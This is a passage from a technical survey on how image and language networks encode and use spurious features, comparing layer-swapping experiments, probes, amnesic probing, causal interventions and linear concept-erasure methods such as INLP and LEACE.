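In one split, encoding accounts for almost all of the total increase of 16.1 points, because a skewed classifier did practically no harm when the extractor was clean. In the other, amplification accounts for about 10.7 points and forgetting for 5.4. The two splits measure different things, so encoding and forgetting do not add up to the total.

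"Encoding" here means an amount of error, not a probe's accuracy. If a probe can predict the background equally well from a clean and a skewed extractor, both extractors encode the background in the usual sense, but this alone adds nothing to spurious-feature encoding.

The method depends on training the mixed networks fairly. Attaching a new classifier to a finished extractor would not be a fair test, because in ordinary training the parts adapt to each other gradually. Tsoy and Konstantinov instead start the clean network and the mixed network from the same weights and repeat four steps:

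1. Draw a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of the same batch.
2. Update the mixed network on the skewed batch.
3. Update the clean network on the clean batch.
4. Copy the shared blocks from the clean network into the mixed one.

Only the unshared blocks learn from skewed data. Every block trains on the same number of examples with the same optimiser settings. Swapping the roles of the clean and skewed data provides a measure of forgetting.

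They skewed three datasets so that a spurious attribute predicted the class. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they blended an MNIST digit indicating the class into the upper-left corner. In Waterbirds they matched the background to the bird, and in CelebA they selected images so that sex predicted hair colour. The skew affected either 15 of every 16 images or 127 of every 128. The remaining Waterbirds images had random backgrounds, half of which would match by chance, so about 97% or 99.6% of all backgrounds matched in training, compared with 95% in the original dataset.

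The four architectures were VGG-11, a plain convolutional network; ResNet-18; ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network; and DeiT-Ti, a transformer. Each network has six blocks. Block 0 is the first convolutional layer, block 5 is the final linear layer, and blocks 1 to 4 cover everything between. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained with two optimisers, AdamW and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

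### No single block explains the shortcut

The first experiments tested blocks one at a time. To test encoding, each experiment kept one clean block in a network that otherwise learned from skewed data. If a single block were solely responsible for the shortcut, keeping it clean would remove the whole increase in error, but this did not happen for any block. The closest result was in ConvNeXt-T, where a clean block 3 removed 76% of the increase on CIFAR-10 with the stronger watermark and 78% on Waterbirds.

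The separate contributions also do not sum to 100%. In DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, the six encoding shares total about 151%, so cleaning one block removes some of the same error as cleaning another. The six forgetting shares total only about 3%. A single skewed block did almost no lasting damage when the blocks around it learned from clean data and could compensate.

Cleaning one block can increase the error. In VGG-11 on CelebA, a clean block 4 in an otherwise skewed network raised the error on clean images from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this block was poorly suited to carrying the spurious feature, so the surrounding blocks mixed that feature with the core features and corrupted them.

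### Encoding comes before forgetting

To allow for such interactions, they then kept the first block from one network, then the first two, and so on, and trained all the later blocks on the other kind of data. A block's share is the increase in encoding or forgetting from adding it to the kept blocks. The table gives these shares for networks initialized with ImageNet weights and trained with AdamW on the more frequent skew. Some rows do not total 100% because of rounding.

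| Dataset | Network | Encoding, blocks 0–2 | Encoding, blocks 3–4 | Encoding, last layer | Forgetting, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (watermark) | DeiT-Ti | 81% | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| | ResNet-18 | 39% | 61% | 0% | 76% |
| | VGG-11 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 76% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 71% | 0% | 81% |
| Waterbirds | DeiT-Ti | 51% | 50% | 0% | 69% |
| | ResNet-18 | 37% | 63% | 0% | 67% |
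| | VGG-11 | 33% | 67% | 1% | 67% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 25% | 75% | 0% | 80% |
| CelebA (sex) | DeiT-Ti | 16% | 77% | 7% | 85% |
| | ResNet-18 | 7% | 88% | 6% | 80% |
| | VGG-11 | 13% | 88% | 0% | 67% |
| | ConvNeXt-T | 5% | 78% | 18% | 88% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features and deep layers mostly forget core ones. Encoding clearly happens earlier in the network than forgetting, since most encoding is complete before the last layer and blocks 0 to 3 together never account for more than 9% of forgetting. But "shallow" overstates how early the encoding happens. In all three convolutional networks, blocks 3 and 4 did most of the encoding on every dataset. For sex in CelebA, block 4 alone did about 60% of the encoding in all four networks. Only the transformer encoded the watermark mostly in the first three blocks.

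The term "forgetting" can also mislead when applied to the last layer. The last layer's share is the forgetting that remains after counting all the earlier blocks, so it equals the last layer's amplification in the second split. In ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a last layer trained on clean data removes 67% of the extra error, even though the extractor learned from skewed data. The extractor's output must therefore still contain the core features needed for that improvement. The other 33% is closer to forgetting in the ordinary sense, and nearly all of it arises in block 4.

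The pattern changed somewhat when networks started from random weights. The transformer's first layer, which had contributed almost nothing, now accounted for 24% of the encoding of the stronger watermark and 75% of the encoding of the weaker one. Background was encoded earlier than before, and forgetting was generally even more concentrated in the last two blocks. The shortcuts also reduced accuracy more, with ResNet-18's error on clean Waterbirds images rising from 7.1% to 36.7%.

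### What the pattern depends on

In networks that started from ImageNet weights, dataset and architecture together explained 83.8% of the variation in where encoding occurred, according to the paper's results section (87.0% in its introduction). The dataset alone explained 45.7%, the architecture 26.3%, and the frequency of the skew only 0.4%. Where forgetting occurred depended more on the optimiser and the frequency of the skew, which together explained 57.0% (62.3% in the introduction). Forgetting was more concentrated in the last layer with SGD than with AdamW, and when the skew was more frequent. In networks that started from random weights, dataset and architecture were the main factors for both, explaining 79.4% of the variation in where encoding occurred and 51.8% in where forgetting occurred.

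Tsoy and Konstantinov used three of the architectures to test whether these measures could help someone choose which layers to adjust to fix a network. They retrained the networks on skewed data while changing the learning rate of one or two blocks by a factor of 3, or their weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by a factor of 10. In another experiment, they trained each network briefly and then froze every block except one. They used regression to test whether the encoding and forgetting shares were related to how much each change reduced the shortcut.

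| Change | Joint test of the measures (F) | Variation explained by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 5.04 | 36% |
| Lower learning rate | 8.76 | 54% |
| Higher weight decay | 0.66 | 7% |
| Lower weight decay | 0.44 | 5% |
| Freezing all blocks but one | 4.07 | 32% |

The measures were significantly related to success for freezing and for both changes in learning rate, but not for weight decay. Slowing the learning of blocks that did a lot of encoding tended to help, and speeding it up tended to hurt. This is evidence that the measures capture something real. However, the regression also includes indicators for the first and last layers, so the measures do not account for all of the variation it explains. It also fits existing results (54 for freezing) and does not test predictions on a new dataset or architecture. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that adjustments to particular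 layers should be specific to the dataset and architecture.

### Different attributes appear at different depths

Comparisons between attributes are most convincing when they use the same network and measure. In ResNet-18, for example, the first three blocks accounted for 39% of the encoding of the watermark but only 7% of the encoding of sex. A watermark is a fixed pattern in one corner, while recognising a person's sex from a photograph requires combining many features of the face and hair.

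A second comparison of this kind uses X-rays. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) mainly propose a training method in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, but they first measured where shortcuts appear. They trained ResNet-18 networks to detect a collapsed lung in CheXpert images. One network learned from the original images, and others learned from images with an artificial mark perfectly correlated with the disease: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place or a small square in a random place.

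Boland and colleagues attached a probe to each of several layers and trained it to predict the disease. They then measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its output from 0.5, which represents complete uncertainty. With noise, the probes were far more confident than those on the clean network, starting in the earliest layers. With squares, a large difference appeared only in later layers. They suggest this is because noise consists of low-level features that need little processing. Their earlier paper, *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It used other measures and found that a shortcut's visual complexity was correlated with the depth at which it appeared.

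The probes may exaggerate the contrast because each one averages the activations over all positions in the image before making its prediction. Averaging weakens the signal from a small square, which affects only a few positions, more than the signal from noise, which affects all of them. A probe that kept the positions separate might detect the square in an earlier layer.

The depth at which a mark appeared also did not predict how much harm it did. For all three marks, the ordinary network found almost every collapsed lung when the mark was present and missed almost every one when the mark was absent.

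### Different measures can disagree about the same attribute

For sex in CelebA, the published results seem to conflict. In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise attributes such as blond hair, froze it, and trained linear probes for sex at several depths, using a validation set in which sex and the label were uncorrelated. Probe accuracy generally fell with depth, so they concluded that shallow layers are best for detecting the bias and chose a shallow layer for their training method. But in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, which also used ResNet-18 and CelebA, the first three blocks contributed 7% of the encoding and block 4 contributed 65%.

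Both results can be right. A probe can easily detect sex in an early layer if, for example, hair length and make-up leave simple traces there. Those traces may be much the same whether the network was trained on clean or skewed data, so replacing the early blocks would change few errors. Skewed training has its effect in the later blocks, where it builds features that make the classifier more likely to rely on sex. The training data also differed, since Tsoy and Konstantinov made the correlation much stronger than in the original photographs, but the difference between the measures is enough to produce the conflict on its own.

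Bayasi and colleagues cite Hermann and Lampinen as theoretical support for the claim about shallow layers. But Hermann and Lampinen's work is experimental, and they probed only the upper layers of their image networks.

Audio seems to show the reverse pattern, in which the background has more effect in deeper layers. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, mixed sounds such as coughs with unrelated background noise and had networks recognise new classes of sound from one or five labelled examples of each. They compared accuracy on recordings with the same backgrounds as the examples to accuracy on recordings with different backgrounds. They repeated this comparison using the activations of each intermediate stage and four classification methods, but did not train a probe to identify the background.

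The gap was present from the first stage. In Conv64F, a small convolutional network, it was about 5 to 10 percentage points at every stage. In ResNet12, a deeper network, it was 5 to 8 points in the first three blocks and about 10 at the final output. Abu Ayoub and colleagues interpret this as the gap growing with depth. The table gives the ResNet12 results with five examples per class. The figures for complete networks come from the main comparison of methods, and the last two columns show the gap divided by the accuracy with matching backgrounds.

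| Method of classification | Gap, block 1 | Gap, block 3 | Gap, complete network | Share of accuracy lost, block 1 | Share lost, complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class average | 6.6 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Linear classifier | 5.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 10.1% | 13.6% |
| Cosine similarity | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| Matching of local features | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 11.3% | 6.8% |

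Much of the apparent growth in the gap comes from measuring it in percentage points. Accuracy with matching backgrounds rises from about 50% at block 1 to about 80% in the complete network, so there is more accuracy to lose. As a share of that accuracy, the loss grows only for the linear classifier. For the method that matches local features, even the gap in percentage points is no larger in the complete network than at block 1. With one example per class, the gaps in the first three blocks are much smaller, between 0.07 and 3.2 points, although changing the number of examples does not change what those layers compute.

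## Testing whether the network uses what the layer carries

To test whether the later layers, g, use an attribute that a probe can read from h, researchers change how h encodes the attribute and compare the output from the edited version, g(h'), with the original output, g(h). A difference is evidence of use only if it comes from the change to the attribute, which is hard to guarantee. The edit may also damage other information in h or leave part of the attribute behind.

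*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and intervention can give conflicting results in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed answers, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

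### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammar to predict words. BERT is a language model trained to fill in hidden words from their context, and its last layer outputs 768 numbers for each word. For each of six properties, such as a word's part of speech, the test has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. If it does no better than a constant guess, stop.
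2. Remove the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses and repeats until a new probe scores within one point of the constant guess.
3. Pass h' to the word-prediction step and measure how often BERT still predicts the right word.
4. As a control, delete the same number of random directions from the original h.
5. As a second control, append the property's true value to h' as a short vector and retrain the word-prediction step.

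The test provides no evidence that the network uses the property if removing it does no more damage than removing random directions. If restoring the property does not repair the damage, the removal must have destroyed something else too. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (constant guess) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | After giving the property back |
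|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name (person, place) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

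Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is encoded but apparently not used. Probes could detect them about 85% and 83% of the time, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction.

That result applies only to the last layer, and only when the word is not masked. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. It fell to 56.9% without phrase starts and 56.2% without phrase ends, which is 0.6 and 1.1 points lower than with random removal. Removing the boundaries from middle layers did more harm. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries earlier in its computation and rely on them little by the last layer.

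To remove grammatical relations, INLP deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage. Adding the relations back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

The second control is also easier to pass than it looks, because retraining with the true values raises accuracy by three or four points even when nothing has been removed. Full recovery would therefore mean an accuracy of about 97% or 98%, rather than 94%. Accuracy recovers to that level for basic part of speech and phrase boundaries, but not for detailed part of speech.

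Average accuracy can also hide where the damage occurs. With the words hidden, removing basic part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

### Repeating the test with more precise removal

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the six properties and compared INLP with two methods that need only one direction per class. Mean projection finds its directions from the average activations of each class, and LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Each cell below gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

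| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP failed the random-direction control for the first two properties, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. It used 779 and 765 projections on a layer with 768 dimensions, so little of the layer can have survived. Mean projection and LEACE removed 41 and 45 directions for the same properties and passed the control every time. When the researchers restored the grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP.

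In the original test, removing grammatical relations seemed to lower accuracy by 87 points. In the repetition, the more precise methods lowered it by only 7 to 15 points, so most of the original loss probably came from damage to other information in the layer. These figures are from a single run, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results in other runs. INLP depends on random factors, which may explain why detailed part of speech passed the control in the original study and failed it here. After mean projection or LEACE, a new probe for the first two properties still scored about three points above a constant guess, so the removal was not quite complete on new data.

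Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. INLP's imprecision is less of a worry for the original result, since removing other information as well would have lowered accuracy and made it look as if BERT used the boundaries. The greater risk is that INLP removed too little, because it removes only what linear probes can find and BERT might have used the boundaries in another form.

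### Checking that the attribute has gone

Many researchers delete only one direction, the weight vector of a single probe. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a two-coordinate example to show why this can fail. Suppose a layer stores the attribute twice, as h = (a, a), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves h' = (0, a), and a new probe can still recover *a* from the second copy. The output changes if the later layers use the first copy, but stays the same if they use the second.

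The second outcome is therefore not evidence that the network ignores the attribute. The first outcome shows that the later layers use the deleted direction, but not that they need it to obtain the attribute. Training a new probe on h' reveals the problem with little extra work.

Jiang found the same pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. After one direction was deleted, new probes nearly always reached the original accuracy. On two of the tasks, that deletion reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting up to 100 of 128 directions with INLP removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%. Even after the INLP deletions, some new probes did much better than chance. In one network, new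 probes fell to chance after 23 deletions but the network still solved the task, presumably by using information in a form that no linear probe could read.

An intervention should also leave other attributes alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both requirements in BERT. Their sentences were of the kind "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The verb must agree with "boy", while "keys" is a distraction much like a spurious attribute. They changed how a layer encoded the number of one noun, singular or plural, and used separate probes to calculate two scores between 0 and 1:

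- completeness C, how closely the probe's prediction for the target noun matches the intended result
- selectivity S, how little the probe's prediction for the other noun changes (a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity)

The overall score is the harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), so doing nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity. The probes were trained on sentences in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated, to keep the probes from confusing the nouns.

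With every method, improving one score lowered the other, and no method was reliable in every layer. Methods that switched a noun between singular and plural were more reliable than methods that removed the information about its number. Unlike Jiang, Canby and colleagues did not retrain their probes after the intervention, because they wanted to know what an existing network could still read. But a probe can make a confident prediction from unfamiliar activations that contain no information about the attribute, which may make removal look less complete than it is.

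### From grammar to spurious attributes

These tests concern properties that help with the task, so removing one that the network uses should lower accuracy. With a spurious attribute, the effect on accuracy depends on the test images. Suppose the network in the running example uses only colour, and gives every image the same answer once colour is removed.

| Test images | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
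|---|---|---|
| Colour matches class | 100% | 50% |
| Colour conflicts with class | 0% | 50% |
| 90% matching, as in training | 90% | 50% |
| Randomly coloured | 50% | 50% |

On randomly coloured images, average accuracy does not change, even though the network used only colour. Switching the encoded colour of every image would flip every answer but leave accuracy at 50%. A test for a spurious attribute therefore has to compare outputs image by image, or report accuracy separately for matching and conflicting images.

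The random-direction control needs no change here, but the control that gives the attribute back works only if colour and class are unrelated in the data used to retrain the classifier. In the original training data, the true colour reveals the class 90% of the time. If researchers append it to h' and retrain the classifier on those data, accuracy returns to at least 90% even if the removal has also destroyed all information about shape. Colour and class must also be unrelated in the data used to find the directions to remove, because otherwise those directions may encode shape as well.

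*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) turns the approach into a formal rule. It counts an attribute as used if a probe can read it, erasing it lowers the task score by more than sampling error, the result holds after correcting for testing many attributes, and the drop is larger than the drop from random erasure. The last condition is weak because any difference, however small, satisfies it.

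### Varying how strongly the network encodes the attribute

Brown and colleagues developed a different test for medical images, which they call shortcut testing. They trained 125 networks that encoded age to different degrees, rather than editing the activations of one finished network. They gave each network a second output that predicted the patient's age, and multiplied that output's training signal by a factor before it reached the feature extractor. Positive factors made the extractor encode age more strongly, and negative factors suppressed that encoding (gradient reversal). They used 25 factors and trained five networks with each, from different random starting points.

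They then trained a linear probe for age on the last layer of each extractor. For effusion, networks trained without the second output predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained only to predict age achieved 6.4.

To measure unfairness, they fitted two logistic curves that relate age to the chance of a positive prediction, one for patients with the disease and one for those without. If β₁ and β₀ are the slopes per year of age, the unfairness score is

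s = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

A score of zero means that neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. Over ten years the odds change by a factor of e¹⁰ˢ, so s = 0.02 corresponds to a change of about 22% in the odds, not 22 percentage points in accuracy.

Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the networks, leaving out the effusion networks that performed poorly. They repeated the effusion test after dropping some patients from the training data to widen or close the age gap between sick and healthy people. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with stronger encoding tended to be less fair.

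| Diagnosis and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | original (gap of 3.1 years) | 0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | biased (gap of 11.2 years) | 0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | balanced (ages roughly matched) | −0.116 | 0.218 |
| Enlarged heart, race | CheXpert | 0.469 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | skin images (gap of 18.6 years) | 0.177 | 0.075 |

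The three effusion results are good evidence that the test works, since the correlation grew when the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease and disappeared when they removed it. Measuring only how strongly the networks encoded age would have been misleading, because networks that encoded it equally well were almost perfectly fair after balanced training and very unfair after biased training.

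The contrast between effusion and acne is less certain. Brown and colleagues conclude that the original effusion data produced a shortcut and the acne data did not, but the correlations are 0.224 and 0.177, with p-values on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The acne result therefore does not show that age encoding has no effect.

The experiment tests whether unfairness depends on encoding, but it does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. Its result applies to the training method rather than to any one network, because each of the 125 networks learned different weights. The test would fail if the factors did not change the encoding enough, or if some groups of patients were too small for a stable measure of unfairness.

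### Switching off selective neurons

Switching off the individual neurons that respond most strongly to an attribute seems simpler than removing directions. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this on object classes in four image networks. They sorted each layer's neurons into 16 equal groups by selectivity (the difference between a neuron's average activation for one class and for other classes) and by overall average activity. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

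Probes did best on highly selective neurons, including those that responded less to the class being probed for than to others. But most groups of these neurons could be switched off with little damage to the network's performance. In all four networks, the group that mattered most was both highly selective and highly active. For "bookcase", switching off one such group in AlexNet lowered the correct answer by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking, while for "junco", a kind of bird, no group lowered it by more than 60.

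Part of this pattern follows from the method. Setting a nearly silent neuron to zero changes little, because its output is already close to zero. Neurons that respond mainly to other classes may be almost silent on pictures of a bookcase, and Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on pictures of the class being tested. Those neurons might still keep the network from detecting bookcases in other pictures.

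A neuron that responds strongly to a spurious attribute such as red may have little influence on the answer, and switching it off can have no effect even if the network relies on information about red from elsewhere in the layer. Random neurons may be much less active, so a control should be chosen to disturb the activations by a similar amount. Jiang compared deleting each probe direction with deleting random directions along which the activations varied about as much. Deleting the random directions removed at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, so the damage from deleting the probe directions was not simply due to the size of the disturbance.

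### Editing the input instead

The most direct way to change an attribute is to change it in the input, for example by recolouring a digit. This tests the whole network and needs no probe. Changing only the attribute is harder with text, where removing a pattern can also change the meaning.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated such edits for networks that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed surface patterns as short computer programs, and statistical tests selected ten that predicted a label in the training data. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. *UNMASK* then measured the average change in the probability that the network gave to the label associated with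 the pattern. In a manual audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits had preserved the correct label.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. The table shows four of the patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Change in probability | Used by |
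|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | follows | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 points | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 points | both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradicts | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | contradicts | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 points | neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test in both networks, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as proof that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that the network uses it. The principle is right, but this is a weak example of it. The reported change of −7.4 points is almost as large as the change for negation and well beyond the required 3 points, so the pattern presumably failed because the change was not statistically significant. The pattern is the rarest of the ten, so the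 test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

On film reviews, the test found no evidence that BERT used any of the 13 word patterns it could check. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because words such as "excellent" express the sentiment that the network is supposed to detect. But the edits had to preserve that sentiment, probably by replacing such words with others that expressed it, so the result does not show that BERT ignores these words.

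Edits can also remove more than one pattern. In a test on toxic online comments, removing interjections along with any other listed patterns in the same comment lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24.3 points. When the edits removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068). The figures for joint edits are therefore upper limits on what each pattern contributes.

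An input edit shows that the network uses an attribute, but not where. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, combine the two kinds of intervention. They run an image classifier on an original picture and on a copy without the spurious cue, such as the background in Waterbirds. At one layer, they replace the original activations at the cue's location with those from the edited copy, and run the remaining layers. If z is the network's score for its original answer, the share of the cue's effect that this undoes is

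W = (z_original − z_replaced) / (z_original − z_edited)

As a made-up example, suppose editing out the background lowers the score from 6 to 2. If the replacement in an early layer lowers the score to 2.4, W is 0.9. If the replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 5.6, W is 0.1. The network relies on the background equally in both cases, but by the late layer the background's influence has spread to other positions. Wang and Lu found that the difference between the two runs first spreads beyond the cue's location, and that replacing the activations at that location stops working in later layers. A local intervention that has no effect late in the network is therefore not evidence that the network ignores the cue.

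### From "encoded" to "harmful"

Even a well-controlled test of use may not show why the network uses the attribute. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) examined this question for age and sex in six pretrained medical networks. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both change the appearance of the optic disc. If erasing age makes glaucoma harder to detect, the classifier may have been treating age as a sign of disease, or the erasure may have removed real signs of glaucoma that resemble ageing.

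To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of similar age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis, and repeated the erasure. As a control, Sharma shuffled the ages and sexes among patients and erased the directions found from the shuffled values. Before matching, erasing age and sex reduced AUROC by 0.032 to 0.090 on PAPILA, a small collection of eye photographs. After matching, the loss was no greater than in the control. For enlarged hearts on X-rays, and for glaucoma in one network on another collection, a small loss remained after matching by age but disappeared when the pairs were also matched by sex.

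Sharma's conclusion that all the losses were shortcuts goes a little too far, because matching would also remove the benefit of using age as a legitimate risk factor. The experiments show that the losses came mainly from the association between age, sex and disease in the data, not from shared appearance. The test could have missed small overlaps in appearance, since it cannot reliably detect effects below 0.005 AUROC and PAPILA provided only 79 pairs. Sharma also retrained a simple classifier after each erasure, so the results describe what a new classifier would learn from the activations, not how an already trained classifier uses them.

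How strongly a layer encoded an attribute was again a poor guide to how much the network used it. On PAPILA, a linear probe explained 65% of the variation in age in one network and 34% in another, but the second lost more accuracy when Sharma erased age and sex. Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide. After further training on PAPILA, one network's AUROC for glaucoma was still about 0.83, but the correlation between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes had risen from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

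The table sets out the evidence for each claim, using colour as the attribute.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The layer encodes colour | A probe beats a constant guess on new images of the same class, with other likely cues balanced | High accuracy where colour and class are correlated |
| The network uses colour | Changing colour in h, and as little else as possible, changes the output more than a random change of similar size | High probe accuracy, or damage no greater than in the control |
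| The network does not use colour from this layer | The output stays the same for matching and conflicting images after a removal that new linear and nonlinear probes confirm | No effect from deleting one direction or a few neurons |
| The use comes from a correlation in the training data | The effect shrinks when networks train on data in which colour and class are unrelated | A strong correlation in the data |
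| The use is harmful | Weakening it reduces errors or disparities that matter where the network will work, at an acceptable cost in accuracy | Proof of use, or unequal accuracy, alone |

Race in the diagnosis of enlarged hearts comes closest of the medical cases to meeting the last standard. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, and some of the networks that Brown and colleagues trained were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For age and effusion in the original data, whether the standard is met depends on how much accuracy a hospital would give up for slightly more fairness.

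## Removing an attribute by linear projection

If a linear probe can read colour from h, the most direct remedy is to delete the direction that the probe uses. Let w be the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. The projection is

h' = h − (w·h)w

Here w·h is how far h extends along w, so subtracting that multiple of w leaves a vector with no extent in that direction. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w·h is 2 and h' is (0.8, −0.6). Every point moves parallel to w onto the flat surface through the origin that is perpendicular to w. This preserves differences between inputs in directions perpendicular to w but removes those along w, so the old probe now gives every input the same score, b.

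A new probe may still succeed, as in Jiang's example of a layer that stores the attribute twice. Four methods deal with this problem differently. To compare them, suppose the layer in the running example outputs just two numbers, h = (y, a), where y is the digit's class and a is its colour. Then 90% of the images lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and 10% lie at (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

### Repeating the projection

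INLP, the method behind the original amnesic probing tests, deletes one direction after another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Null It Out*. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of directions.
2. Delete every listed direction from the original activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict a from the result.
4. If the classifier beats a constant guess, add its weight vector to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

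The nullspace in the method's name is the set of vectors that score zero under a classifier's weights. Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so a direction removed in one round stays removed in later rounds.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, a set of vectors for English words. Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier was 49.3% accurate, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Earlier methods used directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". After ten of those directions were deleted, a linear classifier was 80.7% accurate, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

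The damage was greater on the biographies in *Bias in Bios*. With activations from BERT's last layer, INLP roughly halved the gap in true positive rate between men and women, from 0.184 to 0.095 (the root mean square over the 28 occupations). But accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. INLP used 300 classifiers on this layer, which has 768 dimensions.

The two-number layer shows how INLP can delete too much. The first classifier separates the colours perfectly with weights (0, 1), so the first round leaves (y, 0). A second classifier can still predict the colour from the digit's class with 90% accuracy, so the second round deletes the class too and leaves (0, 0). Stopping every linear probe requires deleting a different direction from the one that makes colour easiest to read.

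### Searching for the most damaging direction

To find that direction, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treated erasure as a game between two players. One chooses a probe's weights θ to predict the attribute as well as possible. The other chooses a projection P that deletes k directions, to make the prediction as bad as possible:

min over θ, max over P of Σᵢ loss(aᵢ, θ·Phᵢ)

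The game has an exact solution when the probe is trained on squared error. Let c = Cov(h, a) be the vector of covariances between each activation and the attribute, and let S be the covariance matrix of the activations. If the attribute is a single number, the solution is to delete the direction c. INLP instead starts by deleting the direction of the best regression weights, S⁻¹c, which generally differs from that of c. In the two-number layer, c is (0.8, 1) and S⁻¹c is (0, 1).

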